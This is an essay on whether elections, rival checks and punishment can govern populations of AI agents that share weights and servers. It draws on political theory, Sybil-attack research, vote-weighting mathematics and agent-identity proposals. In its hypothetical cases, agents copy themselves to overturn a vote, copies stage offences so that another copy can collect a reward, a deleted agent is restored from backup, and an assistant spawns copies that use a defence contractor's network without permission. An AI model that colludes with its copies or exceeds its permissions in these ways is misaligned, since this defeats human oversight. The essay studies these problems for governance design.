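# Do democratic checks work for populations of AI agents that share code and infrastructure?

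## What do democratic checks assume about the people they govern?

A democratic check is an arrangement by which members of a population restrain, correct or remove those who hold power over them. Elections are the most familiar example, and others include vetoes, courts and rival offices. People designed these checks for other people, and assumed without saying so that a voter has one body, cannot be in two polling stations at once and cannot read another voter's mind. AI systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision, often in large numbers, and some writers, including the novelist David Brin, have proposed that they hold one another to account as rivals. Whether they could depends on how much democratic checks rely on those unstated assumptions.

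If a committee of nine people approves a company's larger payments by majority vote, a fraudster who wants five votes has to deceive or bribe five people with different training, suspicions and things to lose. Any one of them might report the attempt. If the committee is instead nine copies of one AI model, a forged invoice that deceives one copy will probably deceive the others for the same reason. A company that dislikes how the copies vote can add ninety more as members in an afternoon. If it dismisses one for misconduct, the replacement may be the same model.

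### What copies share

A *model* is a trained AI system, and its *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds to input. A company can store the weights in a file and load it on as many machines as it can pay for. A language model on its own keeps no memory between requests and does not start tasks. A *machine agent* is a system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions with tools. Engineers build one by surrounding a language model with software that supplies instructions, stores a record of earlier steps and carries out the model's commands. An *instance* is one running agent, with its own instructions and memory. *Copies* are instances that run on the same weights, even if their instructions and memories differ. An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for.

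The nine copies on the committee need not behave identically. The company might tell one to look for fraud, tell another to argue the supplier's side, and give a third two years of accounts to consult. They can have different permissions and even different principals. Two copies with the same instructions can still disagree, because most systems choose their words partly at random. But all nine copies share the same training, along with any gaps and weaknesses it left. An instance's memory is also usually stored text, so an engineer, or another agent with access to the storage, can transfer all of it to another instance. Identical twins, by contrast, grow apart and cannot exchange memories.

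*Shared infrastructure* means the servers, software, storage and networks that many instances depend on at once. Instances can share infrastructure without sharing weights, or weights without infrastructure. Nine copies of a downloadable model would tend to make the same mistakes even if they ran in separate buildings under separate owners. If nine different models ran in one cloud account, anyone who obtained the administrator's password could take control of them all. A company that runs many copies of its own model on its own servers has both problems.

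### Three jobs

A check can pool judgement. If nine people each know something about a payment and vote honestly, they will often do better than one person would. The Condorcet jury theorem states conditions, including that voters judge independently, under which a majority is right more often than a single judge. Other checks, such as vetoes and audit offices, restrain power by giving a rival the means and a motive to block, and they can work even if the rival is no wiser than the office it blocks. Recall elections, impeachment and criminal trials remove or punish people who have abused their power, which discourages others from trying.

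Divya Siddarth, who runs the Collective Intelligence Project, gave a slightly different list in *AI + Democracy*, a talk on human publics and AI. She said democracy is supposed to reconcile conflicting values, gather information from many places and constrain concentrated power. Gathering information corresponds to pooling judgement. Constraining power covers both rivalry and removal, which are worth separating for machine agents because a population of copies might manage one and fail at the other. Shutting down an instance is easy, but finding a second instance with an independent reason to object to the first may be much harder.

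Political theory has no agreed list of what a population must be like before these jobs are possible. The three conditions used here are reconstructed from well-known texts: people have similar needs and roughly equal strength, each has one vulnerable body, and their means of communicating are limited. Most of these texts are about government, property or law in general rather than democratic checks, and one of their authors favored a sovereign over everybody.

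### Similar needs and rough equality

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are close enough in strength for anyone to be a danger to anyone. "The weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", he wrote, whether by stealth or by joining with others. This equality gives two people who want the same thing an equal hope of getting it, and therefore a reason to strike first. They are inclined to peace because they all fear death, want the things that make life comfortable, and hope to get those things by working. Although Hobbes concluded that people need a common power to keep them in awe, which is very different from citizens checking one another, his premises are useful without that conclusion.

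David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) considers when rules of justice are useful. If everything were unlimited, nobody would bother with property, and after a shipwreck people would rightly ignore it. A decent man who fell among ruffians could only arm himself. If everyone cared for others as much as for themselves, contracts and boundaries would have no purpose, each person "being a second self to another". Rules of justice are useful between these extremes, when goods are moderately scarce and people are partly generous. Philosophers now call these conditions the circumstances of justice. Hume also set a condition on power. If some rational creatures were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment, he thought we ought to treat them gently but would not be in society with them, because society "supposes a degree of equality".

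Both thought experiments are close to the situation of machine agents. Copies that pursue a single goal might be second selves in Hume's sense, with no reason to be jealous of one another. They would need few checks among themselves but would also provide few, which matters to anyone relying on one copy to report another. The weak creatures raise the question of unequal strength, which could favor agents over people, people over agents, or an agent with vast computing power over one with little.

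The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart systematized observations of this kind in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He asked which rules any society must have if its members want to survive, and derived them from five plain facts: people are vulnerable to attack, they are approximately equal, their altruism is limited, their resources are limited, and so are their understanding and strength of will. Approximate equality means that, because "even the strongest must sleep at times", no individual can dominate the rest for long without help.

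The same fact explains why punishment works. Sanctions protect people who keep the rules from people who would exploit them, but only while the rule-keepers can together overpower the rule-breakers. If some people were vastly stronger, Hart argued, attempts to punish them would be at least as dangerous as the offences, and the weak would do better to submit on the best terms they could get. He pointed to relations between states, where for centuries unequal strength had prevented organised sanctions and confined international law to matters that no state thought vital.

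Hart stressed that all five facts could have been otherwise, which makes his argument useful for beings he never considered. We can check separately whether each fact is true of an AI agent, without deciding whether the agent resembles a person overall.

### One vulnerable body each

Vulnerability comes first on Hart's list. He asked what point there could be, for beings like us, in having any other rules without one against killing and wounding. He then noted that some animals have shells that make them nearly immune to attack by their own kind, and that if people became like them, one obvious reason for the commandment against killing would vanish. Hart had no reason to mention that each person also has only one body. This lets officials count people on an electoral register, and it lets a court know that it has imprisoned the person it convicted.

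In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), the political scientist Adam Przeworski defended democracy as only a system for selecting rulers by competitive election, because it lets people change governments without bloodshed. He asked why losers comply with the result, and why people with guns routinely obey people without them. Part of his answer is that an election amounts to "flexing muscles". If everyone is about equally strong or equally armed, the vote count is a fair proxy for who would win a fight. The losers learn that they would probably be beaten, and the winners learn how much resistance they would meet if they took too much or cancelled the next election.

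The other part concerns time, and Przeworski set it out with a coin toss in place of an election. Each round, the winner of the toss takes a share *x* of a pie, more than half, and the loser takes 1 − *x*. The current winner has probability *e* of winning again. Democracy is then worth

- to the winner: D_W = *x* + V_W(*e*, *x*)
- to the loser: D_L = (1 − *x*) + V_L(1 − *e*, *x*)

where V is the present value of all the later rounds. If R_W and R_L are what each side could expect from violence, both sides keep to the rules when D_W > R_W and D_L > R_L. The loser puts up with a small share today because it expects turns in office later.

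As an illustration, suppose the winner gets 0.7 of each round's pie, the coin is fair, and each side values a pie 10 per cent less for every round it has to wait. The loser gets 0.3 now and can expect 4.5 from future rounds, or 4.8 in all. If it fights instead, it has an even chance of taking the whole pie in this and every later round, which is worth 5 minus the harm it suffers from fighting. The loser therefore accepts defeat only if that harm would be more than 0.2. Wars kill people and destroy their homes, so for humans the harm is usually well above 0.2. A contender that could restore everything it lost from a backup might suffer almost no harm, in which case the same calculation favours revolt.

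Przeworski saw a weakness in the muscle-flexing argument even for people. Once fighting becomes professional and technical, the larger side is not necessarily the stronger one, so a vote no longer predicts who would win a war. He thought elections were still informative because they reveal people's passions, values and interests, and so show who would mutiny and against what. Among AI agents, a vote may not reveal either which side is stronger or what its members value, since a count of instances may show little more than how many somebody paid to run.

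### Limits on communication

*The Federalist 10* (1787), James Madison's newspaper essay in favour of the proposed United States constitution, gives the classic account of why large groups find it hard to conspire. Madison defines a *faction* as a group, whether a majority or a minority, united by a passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or to the good of the whole. A vote defeats a minority faction, but for a majority faction, which wins the vote, he saw only two remedies: preventing the same passion from arising in a majority at the same time, or preventing that majority from acting together. He did not trust morality or religion to restrain a majority, since he thought both lose their hold as the number of people acting together grows.

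Madison argued that a large republic supplies both remedies. It contains more parties and interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppression. If a majority does share one, its members will find it harder to discover their own strength and act together. He added that among people who know their purpose is dishonourable, "communication is always checked by distrust", and more so as the plot needs more people. For example, if each conspirator independently has a 5 per cent chance of informing, a plot of ten stays secret about 60 per cent of the time and a plot of fifty about 8 per cent. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, and writers on AI dispute whether Madison's remedy would work among systems that can replicate and pool their memories.

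Madison also considered curing faction by giving every citizen "the same opinions, the same passions, and the same interests", but he thought this impossible because human reason is fallible and people's talents are unequal. For copies of one model, it is at least conceivable. Such a population might contain no factions and still be a faction by Madison's definition, if its common aim ran against the rights of the people around it. The condition of similar needs is compatible with this worry. People who all need food and safety have a reason to keep common rules, but they still disagree about taxes, debts and religion, and this disagreement stops a majority from forming too easily.

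In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that if well-informed citizens deliberated without communicating with one another, their many small differences would yield the general will. Factions, he thought, reduce the number of differences and spoil the result. So contact between voters can worsen their collective judgement as well as help them conspire.

Democracies depend on free speech, and Madison thought it would be folly to abolish liberty even though it feeds faction as air feeds fire. Democratic checks are compatible with this freedom because they rely on limits to what people are able to do, and those limits remain when the law lets everyone say what they like. People cannot inspect one another's thoughts or share all of their own, they communicate slowly, and someone who proposes a crime cannot be sure that the listener will keep quiet. These limits even strengthen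 public speech, since a newspaper can accuse a minister in front of every voter, while plotters who used the same channel would expose themselves.

Machine agents may escape some of these limits, since they can pass whole memories to one another and exchange text far faster than people can talk. But human plotters have one advantage, because police can't read their minds the way an overseer with access to the servers can read an instance's stored messages.

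### Rivals with a will of their own

Distrust hinders a conspiracy, but it gives nobody a reason to block an abuse. *The Federalist 51* (1788) argues that ambition can supply that reason: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Both Madison and Alexander Hamilton claimed to have written the essay, and editors attribute it to Madison on internal evidence. Madison did not expect officials to be virtuous, so he wanted each department of government to have a will of its own, the legal means to resist the others, and a personal motive for using them. An official who defended the rights of the office would then also be defending his own interest.

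Under this scheme, members of one department should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another or setting their pay. Ideally, all of them would draw their authority from the people, but through channels "having no communication whatever with one another". Madison allowed exceptions, notably for judges, who need special qualifications and whose permanent tenure soon frees them from whoever appointed them. He also proposed splitting the legislature into branches with different modes of election and different principles of action.

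Madison therefore accepted that branches of government could draw their authority from the same source, as long as they did so by separate routes. Suppose a company assigns one copy of a model to make payments and another to audit them. The copies have different instructions, which are the closest thing either has to an office. But both came from the same developer and the same training, and the auditor may have nothing to gain by guarding its office or to lose by neglecting it. We would need experiments to find out whether instructions alone can give a copy something that works like a will of its own.

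### How far the list can be trusted

Some other lists of conditions have better evidence behind them. Przeworski reported in 1999 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per head than Argentina had in 1976, about $6,055 in 1985 dollars. Income mattered more than any other factor he and his colleagues had examined. Democracies were also more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. Parliamentary systems had an expected life of 72 years, compared with 21 for presidential ones. In a later essay, *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, Przeworski cited John Stuart Mill's view that the elements of democracy are "high wages and universal reading".

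Findings like these do not cover equality of strength or the fact that each person has only one body. Comparative research can only detect the effects of things that vary between countries, and no country has had citizens who could copy themselves or exchange memories. Historical data therefore neither support nor undermine the three conditions. The case for them rests on arguments about mechanisms by Hobbes, Hume, Hart, Madison and Przeworski, and testing them requires populations in which they do not hold. The finding about one-party dominance is, however, consistent with Madison's expectation that a check weakens when one interest dominates the legislature.

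### Two versions of the question

The question of whether democratic checks work among AI agents can apply to two situations. In the first, agents check one another on behalf of people, as when a bank has one agent audit another's payments. These checks succeed if the bank's customers and managers get honest results, regardless of how the agents treat each other. In the second, agents govern themselves, for example by deciding which of them may use which servers or give orders. Success then means that the agents follow rules they have reason to follow.

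These conditions matter differently for agents that govern themselves and agents that audit one another on people's behalf. If copies are second selves to one another, self-government could be easy or unnecessary, but the same harmony would make them useless as auditors. Rough equality of strength matters less when people oversee the agents and can cut off an offender's access, because the force then comes from outside the population. A self-governing population has no outside force to rely on, so Hart's point about sanctions applies to it in full.

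Whether human voters can control the companies that build AI is a separate question. Voters still have one body each and private thoughts, so they meet the conditions that democratic checks assume, though other things may threaten their influence. They matter to populations of agents as a backstop, because when the agents' checks on one another fail, someone who does not run on the same weights or depend on the same servers has to be able to stop them. Consultation alone does not give people that power. Siddarth's organisation has gathered public views on AI in some seventy countries, and she remarked that such exercises do little to constrain power because the people consulted often have no leverage.

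## Who gets a vote when an agent can copy itself?

Human voters can serve as a final check partly because nobody can create more of them in time for an election. Suppose that 100 agents decide by majority how to divide the computing time on a group of servers, and vote 60 to 40 to keep the present schedule. One member of the minority then starts 21 copies of itself, which all vote as it does, and the count becomes 61 to 60 for a change. However large the electorate, the losing side can reverse the result by adding one more copy than the margin it lost by. A human in the same position would have had to persuade 11 members of the majority to change sides, and answer their objections.

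One person, one vote treats people as equals, but it also ties influence to the number of people, which nobody can easily increase. A parent who raises a child to share their opinions usually waits eighteen years for the extra vote, and the child may grow up to disagree. If every instance of an agent had a vote, someone could get 21 more votes by paying to run 21 more instances until the count is over.

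### Proving that voters are distinct

A *Sybil attack* is an attempt to gain influence in a system by controlling many identities at once. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied the problem in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files or check calculations for one another. These networks guard against a bad member by giving the same task to several members, which doesn't help if those members are all one machine using different names. Members know each other only through messages. Douceur argued that, without a trusted authority, the only direct way to tell whether two identities are separate machines is to ask them to do something that one machine could not do alone.

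Suppose each applicant has to solve a puzzle that takes the weakest permitted computer one minute. A machine with 100 times the power can solve 100 puzzles in that minute and pass as 100 applicants. In general, a member with ρ times the resources of the weakest member can present ρ identities. Even this limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time, because otherwise the same machine can pass repeatedly under new names.

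Letting members vouch for newcomers makes the problem worse. If five vouchers are enough for admission, an attacker with five identities can admit as many more as it likes. If 100 honest members run their tests at different times, even the weakest machine can convince a different group of five each time and finish with 20 identities. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority unless all members have nearly equal resources and test all identities simultaneously, and he thought neither condition was realistic in a large system.

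An authority can still fail to limit each member to one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, a 2006 report from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, points out that Douceur offered no method for doing this. In practice, somebody has to check identities by hand or in person, then find and cancel any that are lost or stolen. For agents on rented servers, the hosting company is an obvious candidate for the job because it can see which instances are running and who pays for them. But the company would then control the electoral register, and it may have an interest in who wins.

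Even with a perfect register, somebody would still have to decide whether genuine copies should each have a vote, a harder problem that no test of identity can settle. Douceur's attacker invents members, but the 21 copies exist. Each has its own memory and can act separately, so a registrar who issued one certificate per running instance would be right to register all of them.

Elections among humans can avoid this problem with *proof of personhood* schemes, which give each living person one digital token without recording who they are. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, favours "pseudonym parties", at which people gather in an enclosed space and the organisers shut the entrances at a fixed time. The attendees then leave one by one, and an organiser scans one code from each. This limits each person to one token because each has only one body. Anyone can compare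 the published list of tokens with the number of people who came. The tokens expire at the next event, where a person who has lost one can get another.

Ford requires any such scheme to exclude bots and other non-human entities. The scheme can therefore stop an agent from posing as a citizen, but it cannot show whether two agents are the same agent, because neither can attend in person. An agent could at most carry a token on behalf of its human principal.

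Shapiro (2017), in *Foundations of e-Democracy*, argued that a digital identity must be truthful, unique, persistent and owned by the person it represents before it can support equal voting. If it is not unique, its owner can vote twice, and if it does not persist, the owner can abandon it to escape a punishment and return under a new one. Persistence and ownership are hard to ensure for machine agents even when nobody intends to cheat. An engineer can stop an agent and restart it under a new name with its memory intact, and whoever controls the server can usually use the agent's credentials.

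### What a society might owe to copies

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, considered copyable machine minds that have their own experiences and interests and a serious claim to vote. Because software is easy to copy, these minds could outnumber people within a fraction of a human lifetime. If each had a vote, they would form an enormous majority with control over welfare payments and property rules.

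*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 researchers and forecasters. The participants' median estimates implied that within five years of the first digital mind, such minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people. If each had about one person's capacity, a tenth of them would outvote most national electorates. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously, and the question told participants to assume that the first one would arrive by 2040. Participants also expected public support for full civil rights to remain limited, so digital minds might not get votes at all.

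Shulman and Bostrom were wary of excluding digital minds simply for being digital. They suggested testing any arrangement against the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They also asked whether a special privilege for humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. To resolve this, they proposed asking what rules people would accept for themselves if they could multiply as easily as digital minds.

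They argued that societies would restrict reproduction if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Parents might have to post a bond to cover the child's needs, or apply for a permit under a quota. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would prevent whoever could afford the most "voting-clones" from winning elections, perhaps by making creators share their voting power with their copies. Restrictions that people would accept on themselves may also be acceptable for digital minds with the same abilities.

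Under vote sharing, the agent that made 21 copies and each of its copies have one twenty-second of a vote, so the original result of 60 to 40 stands. This requires a reliable record of who copied whom, so the system again needs a registrar. It also fixes the distribution of power early, since a family of copies keeps the single vote it began with however much its members change. In *Ideas wanted: democracy in an em world*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant proposed dividing votes this way. Another objected to splitting an agent's entitlements among 100 clones, because a hundredth of its property and guaranteed income might be too little to survive on.

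A further suggestion in that discussion was to give copies full votes after a waiting period, once their experiences had made them different from the original. A delay would stop someone who started copies the night before a vote, but not an owner who planned ahead. Another participant thought that requiring a measured percentage of difference would be too easy to cheat.

Bonds and quotas have other weaknesses. A bond discourages people from creating dependants they cannot support, but someone rich enough to post 21 bonds can still buy 21 votes. A quota limits the number of copies but gives great power to whoever issues the permits. Shulman and Bostrom also considered creating a majority of digital minds that would want to protect humans and uphold the institutions that do so, and asked whether engineering consent this way would be objectionable in itself. It could also weaken the democratic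 check, because voters built to support an arrangement may give little warning when it goes wrong.

### Counting instances, weights or principals

Many AI agents may have no interests that entitle them to a vote. People might still let them vote because the results are useful, as with the committee of nine copies that approves a company's payments. In either case, someone has to decide what counts as one voter.

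Giving each instance a vote is closest to human practice. Every agent gets a say, including copies that have learned different things, but the rule offers no defence against the 21 copies. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) rejected the equivalent rule for "ems", his name for computer emulations of particular human brains, because "One em one vote works badly". Other parts of his scenario suggest why. Most ems are temporary copies that end after a short task, many within a working day. An election at noon could therefore have a largely different electorate from one at midnight, and employers would decide how many copies were running at either time.

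Hanson calls all the emulated copies, or "ems", of one human a *clan*. He expects members of a clan to trust one another more than families or identical twins do, and thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of cities and firms. Ems have human minds, so his predictions about their loyalties may not apply to language models. But the instances of one model form a similar group, and each set of weights could be given a single vote.

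This rule gives the 21 copies no extra votes, because they run on the same weights as the agent that made them. But it also makes agents that disagree share a vote. If two rival companies use the same model, one to argue for a contract and the other against it, their agents get one vote between them. The agents could hold their own vote on how to cast it, but then the company with more copies would win. The rule is also easy to evade, because a little further training changes the weights and can leave the behaviour almost the same. An owner could produce 21 nominally different models, and somebody would have to judge how different two models must be to get separate votes.

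Giving each principal one vote avoids these difficulties as long as the principals are people. A person with 1,000 agents has the same weight as a person with one, and a proof-of-personhood token could enforce the rule. But agents would no longer contribute any judgement of their own. The nine copies on the payments committee all act for one company, so they would share one vote, and a copy that discovered fraud by the company could not vote against it.

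If organisations count as principals too, an owner can register 21 companies instead of running 21 copies. Something similar happened in the United Nations General Assembly, where each member has one vote whatever its size. From 1945 the Soviet Union in effect had three votes, because the Ukrainian and Byelorussian republics had their own seats.

### Weighting votes by resources

These rules all fail when somebody can easily make more of whatever the rule counts. Designers can instead base votes on a resource that does not grow when its owner divides it, such as money or computing power.

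*Quadratic voting* goes part of the way. Each voter has a budget of credits and pays *v*² credits for *v* votes on an issue, so ten votes cost 100 credits and twenty cost 400. Voters who care a great deal can buy extra influence, but at a rising price. *Plurality*, an online book about technology and democracy, explains that the votes reflect how strongly people feel when individuals act independently. Copies with one controller do not act independently. A budget of *B* credits buys √*B* votes, but if the owner splits it equally among *k* copies, each has *B*/*k* credits and together they buy

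*k* × √(*B*/*k*) = √(*kB*) = √*k* × √*B*.

Under quadratic voting, one agent with 100 credits can buy ten votes. If it splits those credits equally among four copies, each copy can buy five votes, for a total of 20, twice as many.

Suppose each of the 100 agents in the earlier example spends 100 credits, which gives the majority 600 votes and the minority 400. A member of the minority would have to divide its credits among 442 copies to reverse the result alone, assuming the system accepts fractions of a credit. With one vote per instance, it needed only 22 instances, counting itself. Quadratic voting is therefore harder to cheat than a headcount, but only while the copies share one budget. If each copy gets its own 100 credits, 21 extra copies are again enough.

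To find a rule that gives no advantage to splitting, let *f*(*r*) be the number of votes that a member with resources *r* receives. An owner with *a* + *b* gains nothing by becoming two members if *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) ≤ *f*(*a* + *b*). Two members gain nothing by merging if *f*(*a* + *b*) ≤ *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*). Both conditions hold only if

*f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*).

Setting *b* equal to *a* gives *f*(2*a*) = 2*f*(*a*), and repeating the step gives *f*(*na*) = *nf*(*a*) for any whole number *n*. The same reasoning covers fractions. If extra resources never reduce a member's votes, the value of *f* at any irrational amount must lie between its values at nearby fractions, so *f*(*r*) = *cr* for some constant *c*, which means votes must be proportional to resources.

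Tolerating mergers would not make the designer's choice easier. The condition against splitting alone implies that *f*(*na*) ≥ *nf*(*a*), so a member with 1,000 times the resources of another gets at least 1,000 times the votes. The derivation assumes that each member's resources are visible to the system but that the identity of whoever controls the member is not. Other rules would be possible if an authority, which Douceur found indispensable, kept a trustworthy register of controllers. Without such an authority, a network that gives a vote to every identity able to solve a puzzle will in practice distribute votes by computing power.

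If votes are weighted by compute, an agent gains no votes by copying itself, but agents no longer have equal votes. In a group split 60 to 40, if one member of the minority owns 30 times as much compute as each of the others, the minority wins 69 to 60 without any copying. Hanson thought that weighting votes by speed would be feasible for ems, though it would require intrusive monitoring. He estimates that an em's hardware cost is roughly proportional to its speed, so his rule is close to one vote per unit of compute. A participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that if money buys speed, the rich get more power.

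Shareholders already vote in proportion to the shares they own, so an investor who moves 100 shares into four accounts still has 100 votes. *Plurality* lists one share, one vote among the schemes for settings where equal votes would be plainly inappropriate. Investors can tolerate unequal votes partly because the company is managing their money and they can usually sell their shares. People who depend on a population of agents for their bank accounts or medical records may not be able to leave.

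Some online organisations use the same principle for nearly all their decisions. Shapiro described decentralised autonomous organisations, whose rules run as software on a blockchain, as operating by "one coin - one vote". Osterrieder (2025) estimates in the teaching notes *Cryptoeconomics* that the ten largest addresses hold about 45 per cent of the votes in the lending service Compound, 50 per cent in the exchange Uniswap and 60 per cent in MakerDAO, which issues a digital currency. These figures are rough, and they don't show how many investors hold the votes, because one investor may have several addresses and one address may belong to a delegate who votes for many investors. Ford rejected votes based on computing work or financial stake for human democracy, because people can buy them and such systems tend to make the rich richer.

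### Checks that do not need a count

Economists call a voting rule *false-name-proof* if no voter can gain by voting under several identities. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) cites a 2013 proof by Bu that under a strong version of this property, no voter can gain by voting untruthfully, and swapping voters' identities doesn't change the result. But when three or more options can win and voters may rank them in any order, a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that only a dictatorship is proof against untruthful voting, and swapping the dictator's identity with another voter's can change the result. So nobody can design a general-purpose election that is safe from copying without controlling who registers.

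Narrower rules can remain safe when agents can copy themselves. Suppose a committee has a list of payments and may release any selection of them. According to the 2025 paper, Fioravanti and Massó proved that, for a restricted class of preferences, only two thresholds are safe for each item in a problem of this form, a single vote or unanimity. If one objection blocks a payment, 21 more objections add nothing, and 21 more approvals cannot remove someone else's objection. With a threshold in between, extra copies can change the result.

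Unanimity gives every member a veto, so copying undermines it less than it undermines elections. But any member, including one that an attacker has just added, can block every decision. Unanimity also doesn't protect against mistakes that all the copies share.

Human law has long dealt with companies, which their owners can multiply almost at will. Companies have no vote in public elections, apart from a few local exceptions such as the City of London, where businesses appoint voters. A group therefore gains no votes by setting up fifty subsidiaries, and its owners and employees vote as individuals. But a company can sue a ministry, appeal against a fine or report a competitor to a regulator, and its complaint is no stronger if fifty subsidiaries repeat it.

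People could treat AI agents similarly, by letting any agent report an abuse or pause a payment and having a judge weigh the evidence and decide. Copies could still flood the judge with reports, but they could not win by numbers alone. The agents would give up collective choice, so they could challenge whoever held power but not vote them out.

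## Can an agent without a body be held responsible?

A judge who upholds an agent's complaint still has to make somebody bear the consequences. When the offender is a person, courts rely on the offender's body. The police can find it and lock it in a cell, which stops the person from committing offences elsewhere. Imprisonment also gives the person a lot to lose, because they can't carry on their life outside while they serve the sentence. A court has much less leverage over a machine agent, because its instances may run in several countries at once and an engineer can restart a deleted one from a stored file.

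Suppose that an agent runs 100 instances, all working towards one goal, and that each is worth 1 unit to that goal. One instance can commit a fraud that advances the goal by 5 units. Even if the authorities are certain to catch and delete that instance, the agent loses 1 unit and gains 5, so the fraud is still worth committing. Certain death is about the heaviest penalty a state can threaten a human with, but here the equivalent penalty is too small to deter the agent. Better detection would not help, because the example already assumes that every offender is caught.

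The novelist David Brin would hold agents responsible by giving each one something close to a body. Two law professors and a philosopher would instead give agents property they could lose.

### A registered name and a physical home

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, Brin argued that people usually imagine advanced AI in one of three forms: systems controlled by a few companies or states, programs that copy themselves without limit, or a single machine that absorbs all the others. He likened these to feudalism, chaos and despotism, and thought none offered a way to hold AI accountable. He proposed rewarding AI systems for forming separate individuals of roughly equal strength. Each would have a registered name and a "Soul Kernel", an identifying part of the program that stays in one particular piece of computer memory, though most of the agent's work could happen elsewhere. A customer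 or rival could check an agent's identity by querying its kernel, and refuse to deal with any agent that failed the check. Less capable systems would need a registered one to vouch for them.

Agents would then earn memory, processing power or access to physical resources by exposing one another's misconduct. Brin favours this mainly because he expects AI systems to become too fast and capable for human regulators to follow, so that only other AI systems can catch them cheating. Rivals could also denounce behaviour that no legislator had thought to prohibit. People could start refusing to trade with unregistered agents without waiting for a parliament to act or for every country to agree.

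He also claims that competition between rivals in markets, science, democracy, courts and sport is the only thing that has ever restrained the powerful. This is too strong, because each of those activities also depends on officials who enforce its rules. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) agreed with a reader of his blog that competitive games need rules and referees, and said that politics has to supply them. His scheme would also need someone to inspect the kernels and hand out the rewards.

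A kernel would help a court find an agent, but the agent could also run elsewhere, because the hardware does not stop someone from copying the rest of the program. A kernel also would not limit how many identities one owner controls, since an owner who wants 21 registered agents can buy 21 computers. Brin says that an agent that lost its kernel would have to find another trusted host, return in a revised version that seemed more reliable, or become an outlaw. The penalty is therefore exclusion from trade, which matters only to agents that need to trade under their own names.

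When the rivals are copies with the same goal, any reward large enough to make one copy report another's real offence is also large enough to make staged offences worthwhile. Suppose a report leads to the offender's deletion, which sets their shared goal back by 1. Reporting then helps the goal only if the reward advances it by more than 1. But if the reward advances it by 3, one copy can break a minor rule so that another can report it, and their shared goal gains 2 each time.

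Brin would also let agents that grow while behaving well reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, so that none becomes too strong to compete fairly. He admitted that some AI systems would cheat, perhaps by flooding the world with offspring. Even without cheating, offspring that inherit their parent's goals have little reason to report one another, and registering them under separate names wouldn't give them the different goals that rivalry requires.

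### Tracing an action to an instance

Names still help investigators, who must establish which agent did something before anyone can decide how to respond. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early scheme for labelling instances of AI systems. Each instance would have a unique identifier that combines a code for the system with a code for the instance. The identifier would come with information such as safety documents, past incidents, and the identifiers of any instances that created this one or that it created. The paper defines an instance narrowly, roughly as one user's conversation with a system, so even asking for a new answer to the same question starts a new instance.

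*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes a scenario in which a user sets up an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents through several AI companies. The telephone company records each caller's identifier. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues conceded that the police could probably get the same result more slowly by tracing internet addresses. Other existing tools have larger gaps. For example, the paper explains that OAuth tokens, which let a program use a person's account with an online service, cannot link an agent's dealings with different services or link sub-agents to the agent that created them.

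Users could get around the scheme by lending identifiers to one another, running agents on their own computers with no company to issue an identifier, or pasting an old conversation into a new instance to break the link between the two. If identifiers could be forged, investigators might blame an innocent user who lacked the expertise to prove the system wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore warned against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence. They recommended limited experiments, especially with agents that make financial transactions or contact people.

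According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), such schemes were still in early development in November 2025, and it was too soon to tell whether they would be practical at scale. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose technical standards companies mostly adopt voluntarily, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It invited comments on a project to demonstrate how identity standards could apply to agents. Twelve days later, NIST launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). The draft paper is not binding, but it attracted more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which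 announces a November 2026 talk on NIST's next steps.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but as Chan and colleagues pointed out, people may still not know which system it is.

### Thin and thick identity

Even with a perfect record of which instance did what, we would still have to decide whom to penalise. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes thin identity from thick identity. *Thin identity* means tying each action by an AI system to a human principal, much as banks have to know which customer is behind a payment. *Thick identity* means sorting AI systems into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals, so that penalising a unit changes what it does.

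They illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult AI systems from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody can establish who was running the instance that approved the change.

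Penalising the human or company behind an agent is often enough. A court can penalise someone who ordered an intrusion or a company that carelessly released a faulty product. But the owner may be abroad or bankrupt, or may have taken reasonable care and still failed to foresee what the agent would do. Arbel and colleagues compare punishing only the owner to punishing only Wal-Mart for a murder by one of its employees, which would do little to deter a killer whose plans the managers knew nothing about. They conclude that the law also needs a way to influence the agent itself.

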